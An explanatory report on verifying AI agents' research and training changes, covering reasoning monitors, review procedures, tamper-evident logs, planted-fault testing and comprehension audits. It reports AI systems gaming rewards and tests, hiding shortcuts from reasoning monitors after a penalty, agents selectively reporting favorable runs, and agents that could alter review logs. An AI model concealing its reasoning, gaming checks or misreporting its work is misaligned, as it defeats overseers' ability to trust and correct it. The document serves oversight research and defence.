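Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning can reveal cheating that isn't visible in the answer. OpenAI found in 2025 that a monitor with access to a model's reasoning and actions was very good at flagging attempts to subvert tests. The monitor works only while the model keeps writing down what it is doing.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google penalized a model for taking shortcuts, which earn the reward without doing the task as intended. Google mistakenly applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well.

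Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, the model used words related to cheating 61% less often, but features of its solutions that are associated with cheating became 26% more common. The share of its shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% increase reflects the true number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. A lab that judged the run by searching the reasoning for cheating would have recorded an improvement even though cheating had increased.

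When Google did a similar run with the reasoning hidden from the grader, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention cheating less in the earlier run. That run was small, no production model came out of it, and the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts at the end.

Cheng's quotation describes what Google measured when it analyzed an existing run, but not how anyone first noticed the error. More is known about how OpenAI discovered a similar mistake. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, OpenAI built a system to detect automatically when graders could read a model's reasoning, scanned previous training runs with it, and found that this had happened with several recent models. Anthropic has made the same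 kind of mistake, exposing the reasoning to graders in 8% of training episodes for three models.

OpenAI then looked for damage and concluded that there probably wasn't much. Graders' access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on their scores, and a standard measure of how well the reasoning reveals misbehavior stayed fairly constant. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, mostly agreed and judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern.

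Rare effects remain a concern. Suppose a model mentions a worrying goal in one of every thousand affected attempts, and the grader marks down only those attempts. The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal without changing either of OpenAI's measurements. Checking beforehand what a grader can read is much easier than proving afterwards that the mistake did no harm.

### A procedure for reviewing a result

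The following five steps apply to both experiments and training changes. A lab that ranks its decisions by stakes can reserve the full procedure for the critical ones.

1. Before the run, write down the question, the measure and the stopping rule. The rule might be to train the old and new methods five times each with equal computing, stop there, and compare the averages of all the runs. It should govern only the final test. Wen and colleagues found that agents did worse when they had to follow a prescribed workflow, so the agents should be free to explore first, as long as nobody treats the exploration as proof.

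2. Read raw outputs as well as the agent's report. A good place to begin is the number of runs the agent started, which the reviewer can take from the computing cluster's own records and compare with the number in the report. The reviewer should then read about twenty randomly chosen answers from the model, and the part of the transcript where the agent decides which results to present. For a training change, the reviewer should also open some of the inputs that the grader actually received.

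3. Rerun the final method, and test it on data the agent has never seen. The reviewer should start these runs, because an agent that can repeat them can also select from them. The lab should keep one test set that the agent cannot query at all. Capping the number of submissions in Anthropic's project stopped the cheating only at extreme limits, such as ten submissions over hundreds of hours. The new data also has to be properly different. Some shortcuts that exploited patterns in the math and coding data kept working on test questions that the researchers had deliberately made unlike the training questions.

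4. For a training change, state what behavior it rewards and what else could earn the same reward. This has to happen before the main training run, and it is cheap enough to do before any trial run as well. With Google's penalty, the intended answer was that the model avoids losing points by not taking shortcuts. Once the penalty covered the reasoning, the model could also avoid losing points by not writing about them.

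5. Have a named person accept the conclusion in their own words, including where it applies. For the weak-to-strong project, that person might write that the best method recovered 97% of the gap for one pair of small models on chat data, did nearly as well on math and about half as well on coding, and has not been shown to work on a production model. If the evidence supports less than the agent concluded, the person should accept only the smaller claim.

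In step 2, people are most likely to skip reading the grader's inputs, because they are long and dull. But a small sample can be enough to find a common fault. If a grader can read the model's reasoning in 8% of episodes, a reviewer who opens 50 random inputs has a 98% chance of seeing at least one from an affected episode. The faulty grader for one of OpenAI's models scored 1.5% of attempts. At that rate, a reviewer would have only about an even chance with 50 inputs and would need to open 200 to reach 95%.

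Step 4 can fail if the reviewer works only from a description of the change. Nobody at Google intended to penalize the reasoning, so a reviewer who read the plan would have written that the penalty covered only solutions. As a quick test that doesn't rely on the plan, the reviewer can take a few scored attempts, replace only the reasoning, and score them again several times. If the scores change by more than they usually vary, the reasoning is affecting the grade.

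The list of other ways to earn the reward will also be incomplete. The researchers in Anthropic's project worked hard to prevent cheating and still foresaw none of the tricks their agents used. In a training run OpenAI described in 2025, the agent found two tricks that affected nearly all of its training environments before the team noticed them. Even with a list, a reviewer should therefore treat a sudden jump in the reward during the run as a reason to read more answers, even if it looks like progress.

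### What each step costs

The times in this table are rough estimates for one experiment, reviewed by someone who knows the field.

| Step | Person's time | Computing | What it would have exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the question, measure and stopping rule | 30 minutes | None | InnovationEval: the extra runs, which would have broken the stopping rule |
| Read raw outputs | 1–3 hours | Almost none | InnovationEval: Fable 5's admission that it was fishing. Weak-to-strong: agents that ignored the teacher. Google: reasoning among the grader's inputs |
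| Rerun, or test on unseen data | 1 hour | One training run per repeat, or more | InnovationEval: gains that came from luck. Weak-to-strong: the weaker results on coding and on Sonnet 4 |
| State what the change rewards | 1 hour | A few minutes of scoring | Google: a penalty that the model could avoid by keeping quiet |
| Accept the conclusion | 30 minutes | None | InnovationEval: exaggerated novelty. Weak-to-strong: the limits of the 97% figure |

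Reading raw outputs is the only step that would have helped in all three cases, and it needs almost no computing. It also depends more on the reviewer's skill than any other step, because the evidence may be one sentence in a very long transcript. An automated reviewer can search for such sentences, as long as a person reads what it finds and a sample of the rest.

The whole procedure takes a person four to six hours. The hypothetical lab in the last section had 20 critical changes a day and 80 hours of review time, so applying the procedure to each change would take 80 to 120 hours and leave no time for other reviews. But several changes often belong to the same experiment, and the lab could apply the procedure once per experiment. If the 20 changes came from five experiments, the procedure would take 20 to 30 hours a day, and people could still read the code of each change.

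The computing needed to repeat an experiment varies much more. A single training run in the weak-to-strong project took less than two hours because the models were small, but one of the agents' best methods combined 16 separately trained copies, so repeating it once means training 16 models. Nobody will repeat a frontier model's main training run to check one grader, so the lab has to rely on smaller runs. The person who accepts the conclusion should treat success at the larger scale as a guess until somebody has tested it.

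Owen and Bye think that having to check everything carefully undercuts the value of the agents' research, but Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' ideas than they would have spent coming up with them. These experiences are compatible because Wen and colleagues had an independent score for every idea, while Epoch AI's researchers had to work out which runs and claims to believe. A lab can make review much less work by building the measurement itself and keeping it out of the agents' reach, although somebody has to spend time designing it.

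Wen and colleagues could still understand what their agents had done, but they expect agents to produce ideas that are hard to verify if labs reward them only for results. They suggest also training agents to produce work that people can follow. Without such training, a reviewer might confirm that a method raised a score on new data but not know why. The reviewer could then reasonably accept the measurement, but not a claim that the method is safe to use on a different model.

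## Keeping a record of human involvement

If an approval records only a name and a time, an outsider can't later tell a careful review from a nominal one. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends also checking how often reviewers reject or correct the AI system's output, why they do so, and how long they spend reviewing it.

A log can meet a published standard even if the approver never read the change. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes a standard from OWASP, a software security nonprofit, that calls for the approver's identity, the time, the details of the action and the outcome. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) would add the approver's authority, any modifications, and the information presented to them. But an approver can be shown 600 lines and scroll past them, so a lab should also log what the approver opened.

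### What to record

The fields below follow the five conditions for a review that counts.

| Condition | Fields | What should make an auditor doubt the review |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The files, outputs and transcripts that the reviewer opened, out of those available | The reviewer opened only the agent's summary |
| Understanding | The reviewer's own statement of what the change does and how it could fail | The statement repeats the agent's wording, or would fit any change |
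| Time | Active minutes on each version, the number of lines, and the reviewer's other reviews that day | The reviewer took four minutes over 600 lines |
| Authority | Who could refuse the change, whether anyone did, and whether anyone overruled them | Nobody on the team has ever refused a change |
| Effect | Changes requested, rejections with reasons, and faults found later | The requests concern only spelling and layout |

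*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends that the reviewer write the statement before seeing the automated verdict. This also lets the lab calculate how often reviewers disagree with the automated verdict.

Reasons matter because a count of corrections can overstate a reviewer's contribution. Thirty corrections that only rename variables count the same as thirty that stop faults. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) addresses this by storing the original, the edits, the reviewer's reason, and a flag for whether the person refined the agent's decision or replaced it.

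Somebody has to update the record when faults are found later. Chan and colleagues suggest noting how severe each fault was, whether it was found during review, before production or afterwards, and how much AI systems had helped with the review. These details take more effort to record than any other field, because somebody has to trace each fault back to one change among thousands.

### One record, read by an auditor

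This invented record covers a reward function for a coding model. Its fingerprint is a short code computed from a file's contents, so any edit to the file changes the fingerprint.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | Reward function written by an agent, 150 lines, ranked critical |
| Reviewer | R. Osei, who took no part in writing it; two other reviews that day |
| Opened | Both versions of the code, the test settings, the agent's summary, 20 of 500 scored answers, 3 of 80 pages of transcript |
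| Statement on version 1 | "Gives a point if every test that runs passes and no test file has changed. A model could switch off a failing test in the settings. I tried it and got the point." |
| Automated verdict | "No issues found", shown to the reviewer after her statement |
| Time | Version 1: page open 62 minutes, active 45. Version 2: open 40, active 35 |
| Authority | The reviewer could refuse; only the head of training could overrule her, in writing, and did not |
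| Decision | March 3: version 1 rejected, run postponed. March 4: version 2 approved |
| Statement on version 2 | "Now checks the settings too. I repeated my test and got 0. It relies on the test runner to run every test, which I did not check." |
| Fingerprint | Approved: 7c1e. Used in training: 7c1e |
| Faults found later | April 2, serious: the model earns points by making failing tests slow. The test runner has skipped slow tests since March 18 |

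An auditor might start by comparing the fingerprints. They match, so the training run used the version that Osei approved. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) lists a mismatch between the approved and executed actions among the problems an investigator may face.

The first statement is the best evidence of understanding, because it describes an experiment that the auditor can repeat in a few minutes. However, the record can't rule out that an agent supplied the idea. The rejection is good evidence of authority, since it delayed a training run and nobody overruled it.

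Forty-five minutes is adequate but not generous for reading 150 lines. That is 200 lines an hour, the pace that Kemerer and Paulk found effective, but some of that time went to the experiment. A bigger gap is that Osei read only three of the transcript's 80 pages, so she may not know whether the agent tried other reward functions and dropped them. The auditor should ask her.

The later fault doesn't count as one she missed, because another change introduced it two weeks after her approval. In her second statement, she had named the assumption that failed, but nobody had written an automated test for it. Such a test would have raised an alarm on March 18. The lab can fix this for future reviews by requiring a test for every assumption that a reviewer writes down but doesn't check.

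One good record is little evidence of how well a reviewer did the rest of their work, so the auditor also needs that person's total approvals and overrides. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, someone who never overrides a machine with a known error rate isn't reviewing. Suppose 2% of an agent's changes are faulty and a reviewer approves 300 in a row. The chance that all 300 were sound is about 0.2%, so at least one fault almost certainly got through. This shows the reviews were ineffective, but the reviewer may have read every line and still missed a subtle fault.

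### Making the record hard to fake

People may be tempted to make a record look better after something goes wrong, and an agent with access to the log could alter it too. Append-only storage accepts new entries but no edits or deletions, so anyone who wants to correct an entry has to add another one.

Hash chaining reveals tampering with the storage itself. The fingerprint in the sample record is a hash, and each entry in the chain includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone edits entry 40, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 41, and anyone who recomputes the chain will find the break. *aiAuthZ* (2026) points out that someone with full control of the database could rewrite every entry and recompute every hash. To catch this, the lab can regularly copy the latest hash to a place that person can't change. For example, it could send the hash to an outside auditor every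 night without disclosing anything about the research.

A hash chain protects entries only after they are written. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment on a log that an agent's harness (the software that runs the agent) kept about itself. Researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications. The hash chain flagged none of them, because a false entry gets a valid hash like any other. A log kept outside the harness flagged all 28. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident recorder, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

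Separating the log from the agents is therefore at least as important as the cryptography. The review software and the computing cluster should write the entries, on a system that research agents can't modify. Since agents write most of a lab's code, the lab should classify any change to the logging software as critical. The lab can then compare independent counts. If the code repository shows 400 merged changes in one day and the log shows 391 approvals, someone should investigate the other nine. If the lab runs both systems, outsiders still have to trust it, which is another reason to send hashes outside the lab.

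A digital signature shows that whoever held a particular key signed particular content. An agent running under an engineer's account might be able to use a key stored on her computer, so a lab should keep the key on a physical device that she has to touch to sign. Her signature should cover her statement and the fingerprint of the version she approved, so that nobody can attach her approval to something else.

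### Drug records, software builds and the EU AI Act

Other industries already have rules for records like these. 21 CFR Part 11 sets out when the US drug regulator, the FDA (2024), will treat electronic records and signatures as equivalent to paper ones. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry specification for provenance, which is evidence about where software came from. Article 12 of the EU AI Act covers automatic logging by high-risk AI systems.

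| Regime | What a complete record proves | What it doesn't prove |
|---|---|---|
| 21 CFR Part 11 | Who signed a record, when and in what capacity, and what anyone changed afterwards | That the signer read it |
| SLSA | Which source code and process produced a piece of software | That the code is good, or that anyone understood it |
| Article 12 | That a system logged events relevant to its risks | That anyone oversaw the system effectively |

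Under Part 11, a signature must include its meaning, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. A lab could usefully copy this, since "I tried to break this" and "I authorize the run" are different claims. Each signature must belong to one person, who normally signs with at least two components, such as an identification code and a password, though one component is enough after the first signature in a continuous session. Someone could comply with that rule while signing fifty records in a few minutes without reading them.

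At its top level for source code, SLSA's *Source* requires two trusted humans to agree to every change to protected code, and their approval must cover the final version. The person who uploads a change can count as one of the two. If an engineer uploads an agent's code without reading it and a colleague approves it without reading it, the change still formally meets the requirement. An organization may also give a "trusted robot" a permanent exception. The examples are routine tools, such as bots that move code between repositories, but a lab could try to extend the exception to its research agents.

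SLSA's build provenance would be more useful to a lab. The build system signs a statement identifying the source code it used, so outsiders don't have to rely on the developer's word. A lab could do the same for training runs, linking each model to the exact grader and data used to train it. This would provide the match between the two fingerprints in Osei's record.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The requirement starts on December 2, 2027 for systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses and on August 2, 2028 for those covered by EU product safety law, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. Only remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognize faces in a crowd, must log who verified a result. Most research inside a lab is exempt from the Act.

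*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a log can meet the literal requirements of Article 12 of the EU AI Act and still fail as evidence of human oversight, which is a separate duty. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* interprets the article more strictly. It argues that where people and AI systems share the work, logs should record oversight checkpoints and who was responsible for the final decision, as well as inputs, outputs and errors. The first interpretation fits the text better, since the article requires names in only one kind of case. But a lab that wants evidence of real review should log the extra fields whichever interpretation is right.

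The regimes also differ on how long to keep records. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026) gives the AI Act's minimum as six months. That is too short for a training change, because a fault in it may not appear until the next model. Part 11 requires companies to keep an audit trail at least as long as the record it covers. By analogy, a lab should keep a review record for as long as it uses any model that the change helped to train.

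### Measuring attention

Records of single reviews don't show whether attention is declining across a lab. Bodkin and colleagues propose five kinds of measure that might show this, most of them based on transcripts of staff working with agents. They collected only the review measures, in the open-source study that found a steep fall in comments per line, and most of the others have not been tried. Chan and colleagues propose tracking how researchers divide their time, using software that classifies the activity on their screens, but this software still has to be developed.

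| Measure | What it counts | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | How concrete people's instructions are, and how they maintain them | An agent can expand a one-line request into a detailed specification |
| Interaction depth | How much people question, probe and redirect an agent | Someone who doesn't understand an error can ask for ten more attempts |
| Inspection | How often and how long people look at agents' output | An idle open window counts as reading |
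| Documentation | How complete and accurate the documents are, and how much people revise them | An agent can write thorough documents that nobody reads |
| Review | How often and how quickly people review code, and how much they comment | An agent can write the comments |
| Time allocation | The share of researchers' time that goes to each activity | Thinking away from the screen doesn't register |

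The share of time researchers spend on review also needs to be compared with the agents' output. If that share rises from 10% to 15% while agents submit three times as many changes, the review time per change falls by half, even though the published share has gone up.

All six measures would become less reliable if a lab turned them into targets. If the lab required thirty minutes of review for each critical change, some reviewers would leave the page open and do something else. If it required a comment, it would get a lot of trivial ones, such as praise for clear variable names. Software that tracked scrolling could detect an idle page, but reviewers could scroll without reading.

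Bodkin and colleagues don't claim that any value of these measures separates good understanding from bad. To illustrate the problem, they describe an invented team whose software trains models in many configurations and passes the best one to other teams. Somebody had reviewed every change, and the reviews had taken a normal amount of time. When auditors asked what happened to training runs that stopped early, the team's leader said the software excluded them. In fact, it filled in their missing scores with the median score of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could beat a finished one.

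In the same story, though, the auditors had chosen this team because its output had tripled while comments per line had fallen. Those measures couldn't show whether the team understood its software, but they were useful for choosing which team to audit. A lab should use them only for that purpose until somebody has compared them with the results of real comprehension audits.

### The cost to staff

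A full log of human involvement shows when engineers start work, what they read, how long they pause over it and what they ask their agents. Many people would reasonably call this surveillance. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that time-tracking software could raise privacy concerns among employees.

Close monitoring could also damage the understanding it is meant to measure. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the people who asked questions tended to understand the code better, but engineers might stop asking agents basic questions if their managers could read them. A detailed record also makes it easy to blame a reviewer after a failure, so the log should include her workload, which her manager usually sets.

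Logging gets difficult when it has to identify individuals. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a team that set up logging for Article 12 in about 32 person-hours. The log identified the organization using the system but not the person overseeing it. Identifying that person would have required changes to the login and logging systems, and might have conflicted with data privacy.

Aggregation is a partial answer. Chan and colleagues would report the mean and median across all researchers, which is enough to follow a trend. But nobody can judge a single review from an average, and an average over a team of three hides little about each member.

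A lab can also restrict who sees the details. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts each entry's contents by default and can disclose events one at a time. The system in *aiAuthZ* can erase old contents while keeping a verifiable record of each decision and its outcome. A lab could delete the minute-by-minute activity after a few months and keep the reviewer's statement and decision. Auditors should hold the keys to the remaining records, rather than the reviewer's manager, who has the most opportunity to misuse them.

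The remaining safeguard is a rule against using the log in performance reviews. Bodkin and colleagues want this protection for people who fail to explain their work in an audit, and a lab could extend it to the whole record. The rule is hard to enforce once a manager has seen the data, so it works best combined with restricted access. Part 11 seems to take the opposite approach. To deter falsification, it requires written policies that hold people responsible for what they sign. A lab can do both if it disciplines people for falsifying a record but not for missing a fault.

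These measures only reduce the intrusion, so a lab should also collect less. It could keep full records for critical changes and log only the name, version and decision for the rest. If staff still object, the lab should drop activity tracking first, since it is the most intrusive part of the log and among the easiest to fake. A reviewer can write her statement in a few minutes without being monitored, and it gives an auditor a specific claim to test.

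## Testing and auditing whether the review is real

A review record can show what a reviewer opened and wrote, but not whether she would have caught a fault. To find out, a lab can trace known faults back to the reviews they passed, deliberately plant faults and count how many reviewers catch, or have independent auditors question people about work they approved.

### Tracing faults back to the review

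Chan and colleagues propose "oversight effectiveness retrospectives", in which a company examines a random sample of its agents' output, such as code changes, analyses of experiments and logs from the monitoring of training runs. For each level of severity, the company measures what share of the sample had defects and how long they took to find. It also compares work that received different amounts of review. If defects become more common while the amount of review stays the same, the agents' work probably needs more oversight than before.

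In Osei's record, the fault was found on April 2 but was caused by a change to the test runner on March 18. In a retrospective, the lab would log a serious fault that took 15 days to find, then look up the review of the March 18 change. If the lab had ranked that change as routine and nobody had read it, the lab should add the test runner to its list of critical files. If somebody had read and approved it, the problem is in the review.

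Comparing escaped defects across levels of review can be misleading. Critical changes get the most review but also carry the most risk, so they may have more escaped defects than changes nobody read. A fair comparison needs similar changes that got different amounts of review by chance. The hypothetical lab already has some, because people there read a random 15 of its 300 routine changes every day.

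Over 240 working days, that makes 3,600 routine changes read and 68,400 unread. Suppose faults later turn up in 0.5% of the unread ones. If reading made no difference, faults would turn up in about 18 of the read changes. If they turn up in only nine, reading probably helped, since the chance of seeing nine or fewer would otherwise be below 2%.

Recent work will also look better than it is, because its faults have had less time to surface. The lab should compare each month's changes at the same age, for example by counting only faults found within 90 days of approval.

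The main drawback of a retrospective is that it comes too late to keep a fault out of a model that has already trained on it. It also counts only faults that somebody noticed, and Chan and colleagues warn that a company's existing checks may catch human errors better than AI ones. People can reasonably disagree about what counts as a defect in an analysis. Bodkin and colleagues point out that retrospectives set no threshold at which a lab would have to act.

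### Planting faults in the queue

Airports can test reviewers without waiting for a real failure. Threat image projection software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's belongings and records whether the security officer flags it. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that this gives officers feedback they would otherwise lack because real threats are rare. EU rules require officers at many airports to retrain and pass a test before they return to screening if they catch too few of the planted images. Officers at the European airport in the study caught 88% of them.

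The results can also show when attention fades. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter on airport security research, describes a study of planted images in which detection began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high. The initial drop was only 2%, but the decline sped up as the shift went on. A lab could use its own results to decide how long a review session should last, but it would have to collect them first. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that, in every year it examined, some airports had failed to submit results to the US airport security agency's national database, which limited the use of the results in training.

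Planted errors need to look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 officers rate 600 planted images. The ratings suggest that 34% of planted images at the airport looked badly placed or showed an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for images inserted among loose items in a tray and 8% for those inserted into a bag.

This suggests that a lab should plant test faults in real changes instead of inventing whole changes. For example, it could take an agent's new grader and remove the line that checks the settings file. The reviewer has to read the grader anyway, so the test takes little extra time. Someone outside the research teams keeps a list of the planted faults. After the review, the software restores the missing line and blocks the faulty version from merging, whatever the reviewer decided. Faults that escaped earlier reviews are good ones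 to plant, although they can't represent faults that nobody has found yet.

A catch should count only if the reviewer identifies the planted fault. Otherwise, someone who rejected every change would get a perfect score.

Suppose the lab plants 20 faults in a month and its reviewers catch 14, or 70%. They also catch 30 real faults that month. If real faults are as hard to find as planted ones, those 30 are about 70% of all the real faults, so there were about 43 and reviewers missed about 13.

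Twenty planted faults is a small sample, though. With 14 of 20 caught, the 95% confidence interval for the true catch rate runs from about 46% to 88%, so the reviewers could have missed from 4 to 36 real faults. If the lab had planted 100 faults and reviewers had caught 70, the interval would be 60% to 79%, and the estimate would narrow to 8 to 20 missed faults.

Both ranges still rest on the assumption that planted and real faults are equally hard to find. If reviewers caught 70% of the planted faults but only half of the real ones, they missed 30.

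Airport results give some reason to doubt the assumption. Officers in the European study caught 88% of planted images, while *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95% among baggage screeners. The figures come from different places and tests, so they don't show how much easier planted images are. But at one European airport, officers' scores on planted images predicted their results in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past them. A lab should therefore trust changes in its catch rate more than its estimate of how many real faults got through.

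The lab also shouldn't use these results to judge individuals. With two readers for each of the 20 planted faults, its 40 reviewers would each see an average of one a month, so even a year's results would barely distinguish skill from luck. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling enough data for statistical analysis and using a large, representative library of threat images.

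Planted faults are more useful for measuring review than for improving it. The evidence that they counter the prevalence effect is discouraging, although in theory they should. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets. The only one that worked was interrupting the search with bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback, but it also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did no better than having two people read each image. A lab could try short practice sessions full of known faults, with immediate feedback, and accept some extra false alarms.

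Labs can also tell an agent to sabotage research, then measure how often their oversight systems catch it, but this tests the whole system of defenses and not just the reviewers.

### A minimum level of understanding

Reviewers who know what typical faults look like can catch planted ones without understanding the research well enough to recognize a new kind. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that anyone accountable for an AI system's work must keep a minimum level of understanding, which they call the Cognitive Integrity Threshold.

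They say a person must be able to do three things: test an output instead of accepting it because it sounds right, rebuild the reasoning behind it under time pressure, and recognize when the work should stop. Being good at one doesn't make up for lacking another. An engineer who can explain a grader perfectly but never sees a reason to halt a run would fall below the threshold.

Lin and colleagues want organizations to check these abilities periodically without AI assistance. A software engineer might have to diagnose a deliberately inserted bug or trace the cause of a past incident. If people can't do it, the organization should give them time to practice, have them use AI in ways that demand more of them, add a second reviewer, or move the responsibility to someone who can handle it. Otherwise, it should admit that its human reviewer is only a formality.

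Lin and colleagues also claim that oversight tends to collapse suddenly once understanding falls below the threshold. They argue that the AI system makes up for what people no longer know, so the gap appears only when something unusual happens. This is plausible, but they don't measure the collapse or say how much understanding is enough. A lab can test its staff without settling either question, as long as it decides in advance what counts as a failure.

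### How a comprehension audit works

Bodkin and colleagues' comprehension audits apply this principle. If the people responsible for a piece of research can't explain it to the auditors, work on it stops.

The unit is a contribution, such as an experiment and its conclusion, a new dataset or a change to the training recipe. In the coding example, the new reward function, the trial run and the memo recommending it would together be one contribution.

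| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Onboarding | Auditors with expert knowledge learn the lab's systems and methods, much as a new technical employee would |
| Monitoring | They follow code changes, experiments, computing use and planned releases, and watch for signs of declining attention |
| Selection | They choose contributions within a fixed budget, some at random and others because of their importance or warning signs |
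| Audit | They study the contribution, question the people responsible and write a graded report |
| Response | The lab corrects the problems or appeals |
| Strategic updates | An audit review board and the auditors study trends, make grading more consistent and recommend changes |

The auditors read the code, specifications, results and decision records and draw up their questions before notifying the team. The team then proposes who should attend, but the auditors can summon others who had a real part in the work and disregard anyone who had none. The meeting must follow the notice soon enough that people can't acquire an understanding they didn't already have, though Bodkin and colleagues don't set a number of days.

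The meeting resembles a thesis defense and might last up to 90 minutes. Contributors can use AI assistants to find and display their work, but not to analyze it or produce answers. If an answer draws on something they learned after making the contribution, they have to say so. The auditors ask follow-up questions instead of working through a fixed list. This is how they caught the invented team whose software gave unfinished training runs a median score. The team leader had described the overall design well, and the auditors found the mistake only when they asked to see the code that excluded those runs.

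How much people need to know depends on the subject. The last column applies the tiers to the reward function.

| Subject | Depth required | What an auditor might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Design, behavior of the code, and the research process | Deep understanding | What score does an answer get if a test never runs? |
| Key findings and analysis of results | Good familiarity | What else could explain the fall in test deletions? |
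| The model's internal workings | No more than the field as a whole understands | Nothing that would require explaining the model's weights |

No single person has to know everything, but at least one of the people responsible must be able to answer questions about each important aspect. This is realistic for a team, but it means a contribution can pass even if the person who approved a particular change couldn't explain it. A lab that wants to test its reviewers should ask the auditors to call in the reviewer too.

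The grade is a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A conditional pass covers gaps in less important areas, or knowledge lost when an employee left, and sets a deadline for closing the gap. A single critical gap results in a failure. The invented team answered the design questions well but failed because nobody present could say whether an unfinished run had ever outperformed a finished one.

After a failure, the lab must pause development of the contribution and any release that depends on it, including internal ones, until the auditors have verified the repair. An executive becomes responsible for meeting the deadline. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything, and the lab must withdraw the affected releases and add safeguards. A team can't escape by postponing the meeting, because the work goes on hold if the meeting is late.

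Contributors can ask for corrections to a draft of the report and appeal the finding to the audit review board. The board relies mainly on the record of the original meeting, so that an appeal doesn't give the team more time to study. The restrictions stay in place during the appeal.

Another of Bodkin and colleagues' invented cases shows how narrow the test is. An engineer evaluating a model close to release saw a six-point swing on one benchmark. He ran it again on a different machine, got a normal score and reported that one. When the auditors asked about it, he listed three possible causes and admitted that he didn't know which was right and couldn't justify excluding the first result. The auditors passed him and recommended that he be more rigorous.

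Bodkin and colleagues defend this grade because the engineer understood the weakness in his own work, and because failing people for poor scientific judgment would encourage them to hide it. That is a reasonable way to keep the audit focused, but a pass can't replace a review of the experiment, because rerunning a test and reporting the better-looking result is the same fault that made the InnovationEval write-ups misleading.

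### How many audits are enough

If a share *p* of all contributions would fail an audit, then *n* contributions chosen at random all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the chance of finding at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For example, if a quarter of contributions would fail, 17 audits find at least one failure with probability 1 − 0.75¹⁷, or about 99%. Bodkin and colleagues give how many audits are needed at other failure rates.

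| Share that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |

Seventeen audits are enough to detect a widespread loss of understanding but not a moderate one. At a failure rate of 5%, there is only a 58% chance that at least one of the seventeen would be a failure.

Seventeen clean audits do not prove that a lab's people understand their work. If *p* is the share of contributions that would fail an audit, setting (1 − *p*)¹⁷ equal to 5% gives a *p* of about 16%. The lab can be 95% confident only that no more than about one contribution in six would fail, which is little reassurance if the contributions include graders and training data. After 90 clean audits, the limit falls to about 3%.

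The formula assumes that auditors choose contributions at random, that one failure doesn't make another more likely, and that an audit always detects a lack of understanding. If auditors recognize only 80% of the contributions that ought to fail, a true failure rate of 5% looks like 4%, and the lab needs 113 audits instead of 90. Choosing contributions with warning signs should find failures sooner, but the lab can't use those results to estimate its overall failure rate. Bodkin and colleagues recommend choosing some contributions at random and some by warning signs, and reporting the two groups separately.

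### Objections to comprehension audits

People might cram for an audit. Short notice and follow-up questions make this harder, and the auditors also look for evidence that people understood the work when they approved it. A statement the reviewer wrote at the time, like the one in Osei's record, would be useful evidence. Cramming is harmful only if people start after hearing about the audit. If they study every contribution in case auditors choose it, the audits are working. Bodkin and colleagues expect this kind of deterrence, though the accountability experiments on pilots give only weak support for it.

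Audits might also turn researchers into scapegoats for a workload their managers chose. Bodkin and colleagues protect people's performance reviews, make responsibility collective, and direct the consequences at the organization. These rules help, but everyone will still know whose answer stopped the release. A stronger remedy, from Lin and colleagues, is to move accountability to whoever made understanding impossible. If a team fails because each member oversees a hundred agents, the required repair should include reducing that number, and the manager who set it should attend the meeting.

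A person can know exactly what a reward function measures without knowing how it will change a model's weights. The tiers therefore largely resolve another objection, that the standard is impossible to meet because nobody fully understands large models.

The effort looks modest for a frontier lab. Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of 22 audits, enough for a 90% chance of finding at least one failure if a tenth of contributions would fail. Two full-time auditors would need about three months, including two weeks of onboarding. Between them they would spend roughly 1,000 hours, or about 45 per audit, and lab staff would spend about 150, or about seven per audit. Auditors who know enough about frontier research are the scarce resource. At two audits a week, one pair would need most of a year to complete 90, so a lab that wanted 90 every quarter would need about seven auditors.

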